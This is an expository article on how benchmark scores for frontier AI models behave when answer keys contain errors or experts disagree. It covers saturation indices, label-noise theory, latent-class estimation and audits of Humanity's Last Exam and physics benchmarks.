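# Measuring frontier AI models when experts disagree about the answers

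## What is being measured, and how an answer comes to be contested

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, resemble a written exam. The model answers each question, and a grader (a program, a person or another model) compares the answer with an answer key. The score is the percentage of answers that match. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, and customers and governments use them to decide what to do about it. This method assumes that whoever wrote the key knows the right answers. That assumption has become hard to rely on for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, because they now do as well as specialists on many kinds of question, and specialists do not always agree.

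GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is a typical case. *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast with benchmark builders at the research group Epoch AI, describes how experts reviewed each question and tried one another's to make sure that, for example, a physicist would struggle with the chemistry. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that experts with PhDs score 65% and skilled non-experts 34%, even with access to the web. The best model on that page, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scores 96.3%, about seven questions short of full marks.

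These figures measure agreement with the answer key, not directly with the ground truth (the correct answer). When an expert and the key differ, either may be wrong, and a score of 65% does not distinguish between these cases. The same is true of the model's last seven questions.

### Ranking and rate

People use benchmark scores to judge which model is better and how fast models are improving. Ranking models requires only that the scores put them in the right order. Measuring the rate of improvement also requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of progress, so that a rise from 40% to 50% is as much progress as a rise from 80% to 90%. The way an exam is constructed does not guarantee such a scale.

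Errors in an answer key can distort the gaps between models' scores even when the ranking stays the same. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six benchmarks, including HLE-Physics, the physics part of a large expert-written test called Humanity's Last Exam. Before the audit, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 47.0% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41.0%. After the team dropped the flawed questions and graded new answers to the rest, the scores were 78.7%, 75.7% and 64.9%. The ranking didn't change, but the gap between first and third grew from about 6 points to about 14. On PHYBench, another of the six, GPT-5.6-Sol moved from last of the three to first, with a lead of 0.3 points. Much of the trouble there came from the grading program, which rejected correct formulas written in a different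 algebraic form.

The new gaps between models' scores are not fully reliable either, because on both benchmarks the auditors checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. Removing the flawed ones was bound to help that model in particular.

### Why experts may not share an answer

A question is contested when competent experts give different answers after careful thought. A benchmark question can appear contested for at least four reasons.

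An answer may be contested because the answer key is wrong, and this kind of disagreement ends once somebody checks. One HLE-Physics question concerns the apparent angles between four stars and asks for the value of one expression of the form 1 − cos θ divided by another. The recorded answer was −√2. The physicist who reviewed it found that the algebra was correct but the last line of arithmetic was wrong, and the answer should have been 2 − √2. Even a reader who knew no physics could have suspected an error, because 1 − cos θ is never negative, so the ratio of two such expressions can't be negative.

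An answer may be contested because the question is underspecified. In one question from the PRISM-Physics benchmark, the model must choose whether an electron took 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds to reach a detector, but the question gives neither the distance nor the electron's speed. The answer key lists 33, while GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the information did not determine an answer. Ansari and colleagues describe a subtler case, a question about the energy of a magnetic system that does not specify which of two standard conventions applies. The conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. Two experts using different conventions could both be right, so the question has no single correct answer until someone fixes the wording.

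A question may be factual but not yet settled. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* contains 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. While a conjecture is open, two good mathematicians may expect opposite outcomes, and nobody can write an answer key. A proof or disproof settles the question. Epoch AI already lists 17 of the 68 as solved.

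The answer may also depend on values or judgement. The programmer Simon Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. If one model puts the bird's feet correctly on the pedals and another adds spokes to the wheels, competent judges could keep disagreeing about which drawing is better without any of them having made a mistake. Much of what people want from models in ethics, policy or fiction is more like the pelican than the four stars.

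Experts also disagree about how to sort real cases into these kinds. A question in the benchmark UGPhysics asks whether a weight on a spring can ever return to its resting position sooner with less friction than what is called the critical amount. The recorded answer was no. The reviewer sided with the model, which had answered yes, but added that the question's author may have meant a return "without overshoot", in which case the fault lies in the wording. Ansari and colleagues had two physicists review each of 196 rejected answers from four of the benchmarks, and the two labelled 56 of them differently. In 34 of those cases, they agreed that the model was not to blame but disagreed about whether the fault lay with the question and key or with the grader. In the other 22, they disagreed about whether the model had made the mistake. A third reviewer then decided. All the reviewers saw an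 AI-written preliminary review, which may well have made their labels more alike.

### Saturation is a different problem

A benchmark can stop being useful even if nobody disputes its answers. An arithmetic test with a perfect answer key no longer separates the leading models once they all get every sum right. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call this saturation and set two conditions for it: the top models are statistically indistinguishable, and their scores are near the benchmark's ceiling. Reaching human level is not enough, because models above that level may still differ measurably. If the top models have similar scores well below the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, and a later advance may separate them again.

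To put a number on this, Akhtar and colleagues take the gap between the best score and the fifth best, divide it by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, and compute

S = exp(−R²),

which approaches 1 as the gap disappears into the noise. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks in their study showed saturation. GPQA Diamond is a clear example. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the results page of another testing firm, has retired the test, with the top three models at 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. From first to third is a distance of one and a half questions. With third place standing in for fifth, the formula gives 0.99. That partly reflects a cautious choice, since the authors treat a test of n questions as though it had only √n, which makes the standard error larger. But the ordinary standard error of the gap is about 2.2 points, and the gap is 0.75. A more serious limitation is that the index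 takes the best score so far as the ceiling, and so cannot by itself distinguish saturation from stagnation.

As models approach the top score on a benchmark, doubtful questions make up a growing share of those they still get wrong. *MMGist* (2026) reports a test of 12 models on 23,250 questions that combine images and text. No model matched the answer key on 695 of them, and manual checking found that 27.8% of those were defective. The proportion was far higher in the HLE-Physics audit. Of the 98 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed, 86 had a flawed statement or key, 4 had been misjudged by the grader, and 8 were real errors by the model. A two-point gain near the top of such a benchmark may therefore mean that a model has learned some physics, or that it matches more of the wrong answers in the key.

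Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, says in the podcast that a saturated benchmark is not a problem, and that even one which models saturate on the day of its release tells us something valuable about what they can do. That seems right as long as scores have stopped rising because models answer all the sound questions correctly and miss only flawed ones. Checking this requires people who can still tell a sound question from a flawed one.

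### When the model passes its judge

Without a dependable answer key, the obvious alternative is to use the models and form an opinion. In late 2025 the software engineer Sean Goedecke gave a reason to distrust such opinions in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*. OpenAI's GPT-5 had been poorly received at launch, but three months later Goedecke preferred its coding version to any rival for his own work. He explains this by comparison with conversation between people. You can recognize someone less capable than you because they lose the thread or contradict themselves. Someone more capable may confuse you, but so may someone talking nonsense, and it is hard to tell the two apart. A person judging steadily improving models should therefore see rapid progress until the models reach their own level, and a plateau after that.

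Goedecke uses chess as an illustration. He says he is not a strong player, and he would lose to the engines of the early 1980s. If there were no objective way to measure chess ability, he would have been impressed as engines went from laughable to unbeatable for him, but he would have noticed no improvement after that, even though modern engines have about double the rating of those early ones.

*On Identifying Human Capital*, a review of psychological studies, lends the premise some support. It concludes that most people have flawed expertise themselves and therefore often fail to recognise genius or superior ideas in others. The review concerns people judging other people, so it applies to AI only by analogy. A judge's ability also varies by subject, and someone outclassed by a model in algebra may still catch its blunders in the code they maintain. Goedecke's own remedy relies on this,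 since it involves giving the model a problem you are already working on and accepting that finding out will be slow. In the chess case, engines can also be judged by who wins, which a spectator can see without understanding any of the moves.

The journalist Garrison Lovely made a similar complaint earlier. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, an essay that TIME published on 8 January 2025, argued against a wave of articles claiming that AI had hit a wall. A companion post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, called progress "increasingly illegible". Lovely's explanation was that few people do graduate-level science, so ordinary users never ask the questions on which models were improving, not that models have outclassed them as judges, as in Goedecke's account. The evidence, now dated, included a rise in the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real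 software, from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Lovely also cited a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers on AI speeding up the discovery of materials, but MIT, Toner-Rodgers's university, later concluded that the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse.

Goedecke's argument does not show that models are still improving. If two successive releases are both already beyond a judge's ability to tell them apart, the judge will notice no difference whether progress has continued or stopped. Because that observation is about equally probable under either hypothesis, by Bayes' rule it should leave one's opinion roughly unchanged. Goedecke puts the point conditionally and concedes that it makes an "underwhelming explanation". It does count against critics who infer that progress has stopped from their own impressions of each new release, and equally against enthusiasts who infer hidden progress from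 the same impressions.

### Four conditions for failure

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, carry the worry from the individual judge to benchmarking as a whole. They define a "post-comprehension regime", in which ordinary benchmarks no longer register any significant improvement in frontier models. In that regime at least one of the following holds:

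1. People cannot reliably write questions that are hard enough.
2. People cannot in practice verify a reference answer, even when a model proposes one.
3. People cannot assess a whole answer, such as a fifty-page proof.
4. People cannot tell a difficult question from an ambiguous or ill-posed one.

Marro and colleagues believe that the field is already entering this regime. That looks premature for exam-style physics. Ansari and colleagues audited CritPt, a benchmark of research-level problems whose official solutions are not public, and their specialists worked out their own reference answers for 54 challenges, sometimes with AI tools. This was possible, though each problem needed a specialist in the right subfield and 14 of the 70 challenges went unaudited for lack of people. The Erdős conjectures show that hard questions have not run out either, but open conjectures work as a benchmark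 only because a computer can check a proof that no one had in advance. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) concludes more narrowly that one type of benchmark is obsolete, the type made up of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in several hours and do better than models. It recommends giving up at least one of those features.

Mistaking ambiguity for difficulty is the condition closest to present practice. People took scores below 50% on HLE-Physics as evidence that advanced physics is hard for models, until physicists read the questions one at a time. The physicists could mostly tell ambiguous questions from difficult ones, so the earlier mistake came more from a lack of effort than from a lack of understanding. Questions of value are harder to resolve. Marro and colleagues propose having models challenge one another's answers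 while people rule on narrow claims of error. This remedy requires an error that someone can point to, and they leave open whether it can work for ethical reasoning, creative writing or policy analysis.

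## Theory: what a score means when the answer key can be wrong

The effect of a faulty key is easiest to work out for an exam in which every question has two options and exactly one of them is correct. Suppose that a model picks the correct option with probability p, and that the key lists the correct option with probability q. The model matches the key when both are right, and also when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong option to choose. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the model is no more likely to slip on a miskeyed question than on any other. The model's expected score is then

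a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

A model that is right 90% of the time, marked against a key that is right 90% of the time, should score 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. Rearranging the formula gives

a = (2q − 1)p + (1 − q),

so each point of true accuracy adds only 2q − 1 points to the score, and any true gap between two models shrinks by the same factor. A gap of 10 points appears as 8 points when q is 0.9 and as 2 points when q is 0.6. When q is 0.5 it disappears, because a key made of coin tosses matches every model half the time.

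As long as q is above 0.5, the models stay in the right order on average, even if the key is less accurate than the models. Cormack and Kołcz describe such a case in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*. Labels taken from users' feedback contained more errors than the best spam filters made, even when those filters were trained on labels of that kind. If the errors in the labels are independent of the filters' errors, the labels can still rank the filters, though a perfect filter would score only q.

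*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for any number of options. It assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the correct answer, and that the correct label is still the most likely one. A perfect classifier then has the highest expected score, which is one minus the label error rate. In the paper's toy example, a quarter of the labels are wrong, so the perfect classifier scores 75%.

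The theorem's guarantee covers only the perfect classifier. An answer key might be right whenever the true answer is "yes" but wrong on 40% of the questions whose true answer is "no". A mistake on a "yes" question would then lower a model's score by one mark, while a mistake on a "no" question would lower it by 0.2 marks on average, because the key often contains the same mistake. A model with three errors on "no" questions would therefore tend to outscore a model with one error on a "yes" question.

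Under the straight-line formula, if q is the same throughout an exam, equal gains in true accuracy produce equal gains in score, so key errors alone cannot make steady progress appear to slow down. But keys are probably less reliable on harder questions. If q is 0.98 on the easy half of an exam and 0.7 on the hard half, gains in true accuracy are multiplied by 0.96 in the score for the easy half and by only 0.4 in the score for the hard half. A model family that masters the easy half first and then improves on the hard half at the same pace will appear to slow down.

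### How many questions it takes

A smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) analyse this by giving each question a value G, which is +1 if only the better model matches the key, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 if both models give the same answer. The average of G over the exam is the gap in score, and its expected value is (2q − 1)ε, where ε is the true gap.

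When two models give different answers to a two-option question, exactly one of them matches the key, whatever the key happens to list. The share of questions on which they differ, D, therefore doesn't depend on q. Errors in the key weaken the signal and leave the noise almost as it was. The variance of G is D − (2q − 1)²ε², and requiring the expected gap to be two standard errors wide gives the number of questions as

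n = 4 [ D / ((2q − 1)²ε²) − 1 ].

As the key gets worse, n grows at least as fast as 1/(2q − 1)². The table shows the result for two models that are right 90% and 80% of the time and err independently, so D = 0.26.

| Share of the key that is right | Expected gap in score | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points | 100 |
| 90% | 8 points | 159 |
| 60% | 2 points | 2,596 |
| 50% | none | no number is enough |

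Frontier models are usually closer in accuracy than this. For two models that are right 97% and 95% of the time, the same formula gives 766 questions with a perfect key and about 1,200 with a key that is 90% right. Both are several times the number of questions in GPQA Diamond.

Dorner and Hardt prove that the best way to find the better of two classifiers on a large fixed budget of labels is to buy one label for each of as many questions as possible, rather than several labels per question for a majority vote. Suppose that each annotator is right 80% of the time. A vote of three is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the factor 2q − 1 from 0.6 to 0.79. This helps about as much as having 1.7 times as many questions, but the same money would have bought single labels for three times as many. One exception is when unlabelled questions are themselves expensive, which is probably true of most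 frontier benchmarks, since a specialist may need days to write one good problem. Another is when label errors favour the worse model.

### When a model shares the key's mistakes

Except in the case where the key erred only on "no" questions, the calculations so far assumed that the key's errors were random and affected every model alike. Without that assumption, even the ranking of the models can be wrong. Suppose the key is right on 90 of 100 two-option questions and wrong on the other 10, and two models get the following results.

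| | Truly right on the 90 sound questions | Truly right on the 10 miskeyed questions | Truly right in all | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 89 | 7 | 96 | 92 |
| Model B | 88 | 1 | 89 | 97 |

On a miskeyed question, a model gains a mark by giving the same wrong answer as the key. Model A gains 3 marks this way and model B gains 9. A is 7 points more accurate than B but scores 5 points lower. A third model that answered every question correctly would score 90 and come last.

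A leads by 1 on the sound questions and by 6 on the miskeyed ones. Its true lead is the sum of these (7), but its lead in score is the first minus the second (−5). The ranking reverses whenever the better model's lead on the miskeyed questions is larger than its lead on the sound ones. This becomes more likely as models approach the top of a benchmark, because little room is left for a lead on the sound questions.

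Dorner and Hardt express the same condition in terms of the questions on which the models differ. Let q_b be the key's accuracy where only the better model is right, and q_w its accuracy where only the worse model is right. If q_b is at least as large as q_w, and both are above one half, the better model scores higher on average. If A is right wherever B is right, then A alone is right on seven questions, and the key is correct on only one of them, so q_b is 1/7.

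A worse model can come to share a key's errors by training on part of the test, as Dorner and Hardt mention. It may also have learned a misconception from the same textbooks as the person who wrote the key. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) found one model that agreed with 78% of the labels the study had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Either contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark would produce this result.

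Simulations that add random errors cannot detect this problem. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark that covers many countries, flipped labels at random 1,000 times, at rates based on how often the judges had disagreed. The model rankings barely changed, with average rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98. The paper notes that this result does not rule out systematic bias. Random flips are independent of the models' errors by construction, so they were unlikely to change the rankings much.

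Scores still limit a model's true accuracy to a range when nothing is known about how its errors overlap with the key's. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) derives upper and lower bounds on a classifier's true error rate when its errors and the labeller's are not independent. For a two-option exam, the bounds can be found by counting. Model A disagrees with the key on 8 questions, and the key is wrong on 10. If all 8 disagreements fall on miskeyed questions, A has made 2 errors. If none do, it has made 18, so its true accuracy is between 82% and 98%. The same reasoning puts B between 87% and 93%. These ranges overlap, so the two scores and the key's error rate do not determine which model is better.

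A correction formula cannot solve this problem, because every such formula assumes something about the overlap. If the model's errors are independent of the key's, the formula at the start of this section converts a score of 82% against a key that is 90% right into a true accuracy of 90%. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of small programs that mark models' answers, assumes instead that a program is equally likely to match a reference label whether that label is right or wrong. With the same figures, this assumption gives a true accuracy of 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1, or about 76%. Although both assumptions sound like independence, the first corrects the score upwards and the second corrects it downwards.

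### When the key is a majority of experts

Often q is unknown because expert opinion is the best evidence available, and the key records a panel's majority answer. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, ask what score a competent expert should get against such a key. They model each answer as a biased coin toss. If a share p_d of the panel chose the majority label, another expert with similar training will choose it with probability p_d. The expert's expected accuracy over N questions is therefore p_d, with a standard error of √(p_d(1 − p_d)/N).

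High scores then require high agreement. On 100 questions with a p_d of 0.9, an expert has a 99% chance of scoring at least 80. With a p_d of 0.6, the chance is about 1 in 60,000. The expert is equally skilled in both cases, but the majority label is harder to predict in the second. As p_d approaches 0.5, the expert's expected score approaches that of someone tossing a coin.

Elangovan and colleagues tested the idea on CheXpert, a Stanford collection of chest X-rays. Five radiologists had independently labelled 500 test images for the presence or absence of various findings, and their majority view was the answer key. Three other radiologists and four AI models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.1) then labelled the same images. The researchers grouped the results for each finding by whether five, four or three of the panel had agreed. The three radiologists' results roughly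 matched the coin-toss model's predictions, with an average accuracy of 0.95 where the panel was unanimous and 0.63 where it had split three to two.

Much of the paper's evidence uses a measure called F1, which combines two others. Precision is the share of a reader's positive reports that are correct, and recall is the share of the real positives that the reader finds. F1 is their harmonic mean,

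F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if both are high. Unlike accuracy, it gives no credit for correctly reporting that nothing is there. This makes it sensitive to how common the finding is. If 1% of images are positive and p_d is 0.9, the coin-toss model gives an expert an accuracy of 0.9, a precision of 0.08 and an F1 of 0.15.

The clearest example is the finding "support devices", such as tubes and pacemakers.

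| Panel agreement | X-rays | F1: radiologists | F1: Gemini 3 | F1: GPT-5.1 | Accuracy: radiologists | Accuracy: Gemini 3 | Accuracy: GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

On images where the panel was unanimous, the radiologists were 22 points ahead of both models on F1. Where the panel split three to two, the radiologists' F1 fell to 0.72, while the four models averaged 0.76, about the same as on the unanimous images. Someone who saw only the three-to-two results might conclude that the models read X-rays slightly better than radiologists do.

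That last row is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. It covers only 50 X-rays, and although the models lead on F1, the radiologists are still more accurate. The two measures differ because the majority reported a device in 58% of these images, and F1 only lightly penalizes a reader who says yes too often. Somebody who reported a device in every image would get an F1 of 0.73, which is also above the radiologists. Gemini 3's F1 and accuracy imply that it reported a device in at least 46 of the 50. The gap did narrow on both measures (for Gemini 3, from 26 points of accuracy to 5), but the models' lead seems to result from using F1.

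The paper's figures for an enlarged heart need similar care. Over all 500 images, Gemini 3's F1 was 0.66 and the radiologists' was 0.68, which suggests they performed about equally well. On the 162 unanimous images, Gemini 3's F1 was 0.35 and the radiologists' was 0.70, but only six of those images (3.7%) were positive.

Low agreement also obscures differences between models. Gemini 2.5 appeared to be better than Gemini 3 on the split X-rays, but worse on the unanimous ones. Larger samples are available from MNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The accuracy of four language models ranged from 0.69 to 0.89 on 5,759 pairs with unanimous labels, and from 0.50 to 0.61 on 1,599 pairs with three-to-two labels. The models ranked in the same order in both groups, but the gap between best and worst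 was 20 points on the unanimous pairs and 11 on the split ones. The agreement formula predicts this pattern if split labels are less reliable, although split items may also be harder for other reasons.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend that when experts themselves do not score highly, researchers collect several labels per question and report results separately for each level of agreement. For questions with two options, they would not draw conclusions about quality from any overall score below 80%. They also recommend reporting the size of each group, the number of labels behind each answer and the proportion of positives.

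This is good advice for reading a published comparison, and fairly easy to follow if the individual labels still exist. But as Lehner (2014) had already pointed out in *Testing the accuracy of automated classification systems using only expert ratings*, cases on which experts agree are almost certainly easier than average. They are also the cases on which frontier models' scores are most likely to be saturated. Results by agreement level can therefore show which model is better on settled questions without showing which is better on contested ones, where the models may differ most.

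Another limit, which Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge, is that their model treats majority opinion as the truth. An AI model that detected something most radiologists miss would lose marks for it. An AI model can also score above the agreement rate, although the paper claims that at 60% agreement the expected accuracy of any classifier, human or machine, is about 60%. Suppose that 60% of all radiologists would report a device in a certain kind of image. A panel of five will side with that majority about 68% of the time. By the agreement formula, a single radiologist will match the panel about 54% of the time, while an AI model that always gave the profession's majority view would match it 68% of the time. An AI model can therefore outscore individual experts by predicting expert opinion well, without being any better than they are at identifying what is in the patient's chest.

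### Estimating accuracy without a trusted key

Agreement between judges gives some information about their accuracy. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) notes that human experts who compare chatbots' answers agree about 80% of the time, and that this figure alone does not settle whether their disagreement is concerning. For example, on questions with two options and one correct answer, 80% agreement means that each judge is right about 89% of the time if the two are equally accurate and err independently. If their errors may overlap in any way, their average accuracy can be anything from 10% to 90%.

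Latent-class methods start from the same idea but use more judges. They treat the correct answer as a hidden ("latent") variable and estimate the error rates that best explain the pattern of agreement. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced the best-known version for patients' records, where several clinicians may record different answers and the true one is unavailable. The procedure starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority view. It estimates how often each judge departs from those answers, then re-estimates the answers with more weight on the judges who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. With even prior odds, one judge who is right 95% of the time outweighs two who are right 70% of the time and give the opposite answer, because the first judge's answer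 is favored by 19 to 1 and the other two together favor theirs by only about 5.4 to 1.

It may seem odd that this can work without a single known answer, but a small case shows how. Three judges answer many yes-or-no questions, and each is equally accurate on both kinds. If their errors are independent, the rate a₁₂ at which the first two agree follows the same formula as a model's score, and so

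2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

The other two pairs give two more equations, and together they yield

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

Suppose the first and second judges agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and the first judge is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third. The only other assumption needed is that the judges do better than chance, because the equations also have a solution in which the judges are wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

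Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed that two judges can be enough if there are two populations. Their judges were medical tests, applied to two groups with different rates of disease. Each test has two unknown error rates, one for the sick and one for the healthy, and each group has an unknown share of sick people, which makes six unknowns. In each group the two tests can give four combinations of results, whose proportions add up to one, so each group supplies three independent figures and the two groups supply six. The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both groups.

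Lehner applied this kind of reasoning to systems that may be better than their judges, and found in simulations that fallible judges can in principle measure such systems. With five possible answers, three experts who were each right only 60% of the time, and 5,000 cases, the method estimated the accuracy of a system that was right 90% of the time at close to 90%. With 200 cases, the estimates were mostly within 10 points of the true accuracy. They became useless with 50 cases and experts who were right 40% of the time. When Lehner made some cases harder than others and some errors more likely than others, the method tended to underrate very good systems.

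All these methods assume conditional independence, meaning that once the correct answer is fixed, one judge's response gives no information about another's. Suppose the three judges from the earlier example are each actually right 80% of the time, but the first two attended the same school and share many mistakes, so they agree on 90% of questions. Each agrees with the third on 68%, as independent judges would. The equations now give estimated accuracies of 95% for the first two and 70% for the third, because they count agreement on shared mistakes as evidence of skill. This underrates the only independent judge. With three agreement rates and three unknowns, the fit is also perfect, so the error can't be detected from those rates.

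More data do not fix this. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to give the same result in sick patients. They created 504,000 data sets and fitted each one with a model that assumed independence. The model's estimates of the proportion of sick patients that the two correlated tests detect were typically 9 percentage points too high. For those two tests, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so about 18% of the time, and about 5% in the largest samples. Standard checks of fit did little to reveal which tests were correlated. One common check identified the correct pair in 12% of data sets and wrongly flagged the two independent tests in 65%.

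Okkaoglu and colleagues explain that the fitted model most closely matches the highest rate of agreement, which is usually between the correlated pair, and fits less well elsewhere. The method did much better when the independent tests were far more accurate than the correlated ones.

Contested questions make conditional independence hard to satisfy. Experts trained in the same tradition may make the same mistakes, and so may language models trained on much the same text. Lehner's method also assumes that every case has a unique correct answer. If experts divide into two schools over a question of value, a latent-class method can still sort the answers into two classes and produce an error rate for every judge, even though there may be no correct answer to measure errors against. Lehner also warns against using the method on forecasts, because experts who predict an event are not observing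 it. Judges who read the same X-ray each have evidence of what it shows, but forecasters may all rely on the same mistaken theory.

In practice, researchers often add some answers they trust. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the Dawid and Skene method to combine the labels of two language models, assumed their errors were independent, and started the procedure from 400 human labels. With only two models and one set of items, the method has more unknowns than observed proportions, so much of the result depends on those 400 labels and on the prior assumptions about the models' accuracy.

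## Evidence from tests with an answer key

Errors in an answer key matter most when the leading models score close to each other and to the top of the scale. To find out how common this is, Akhtar and colleagues gathered 60 text-only benchmarks from 61 reports by model developers and from widely cited papers. They gave each benchmark a score from 0 to 1 on a saturation index. Twenty-nine of the 60 scored at least 0.7, which the paper counts as high, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

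The "nearly half" figure is less certain than it looks, because it depends on the cautious choice to treat a test of n questions as though it had only √n questions. When the researchers used the full n, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same band out of five. Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, because a larger test has a smaller standard error, so the same gap between models gives a lower index. The effect of age is modest. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and this trend was not statistically significant by itself.

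Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, though the groups differed in age overall and the researchers treat the comparison with caution. Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks saturated half as often as public ones, about one of the four would be saturated instead of two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

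Keeping test sets hidden may still be worthwhile because it makes models' scores less likely to come from memorized answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave hidden test sets more weight when it revised its index of model ability in September, to prevent gaming. A hidden test will saturate like any other once models learn the skill it measures.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to withstand saturation. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark in January 2025, and *Nature* published the paper a year later as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). HLE has 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool, equivalent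 to $200 per question in the final set.

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam tested submitted questions on frontier models and dropped those that the models answered correctly. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, traces the exam's errors to this rule. The rule was meant to select hard questions, but it can also keep questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that gives the right answer to one is marked wrong.

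Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong answer in the key. The screening models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, so 190 sound questions survive. The models match a wrong key only 5% of the time, so about 48 of the 50 miskeyed questions also survive. The share of miskeyed questions rises from 5% to 20%. If better screening models answer 95% of the sound questions correctly, only about 48 sound questions survive, and half of the exam is miskeyed. Better screening models therefore make careful checking afterwards more important.

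Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was not checked thoroughly enough. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully verify the answer. In April 2025, Scale AI finalised the set after removing questions that a web search could answer and errors that people had reported for a reward.

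Three months later FutureHouse, which develops AI agents for searching the scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. It used one of its own agents and outside specialists. According to Ríos's summary, peer-reviewed work supported only about 50% of the recorded answers and directly contradicted about 30%. The other 20% were "nuanced", meaning that the verdict depended on how the question was interpreted. A conflict with published work does not prove an answer wrong, and an AI agent may misread a paper.

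Phan and colleagues then revised their paper and reported their own review. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health. When one dissenting reviewer was enough to count against a question, the figure rose to 25%, close to what FutureHouse had found. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong.

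With 18% or 29% of the recorded answers wrong, a model that is always right would score only 82% or 71%. In August 2026, the best results in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* were 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. If the error rates in biology and chemistry are typical of the whole exam, that score is already near the highest a model can get by answering correctly. The physics audit described earlier gives little reason to think that the error rates in those two fields are unusually high.

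The low initial scores also reflect how the questions were selected. Scale AI reported that models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly when the exam was new. The organisers had just removed the questions that such models could answer, so the scores were bound to be low however much the models knew about the subjects. The rise since then reflects both real progress and a starting point that this selection had lowered.

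The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions. Half test reasoning and half test knowledge, and 272 include an image. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* uses it in place of the original, now a "legacy" test. In October 2026, the firm's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* reported a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5.

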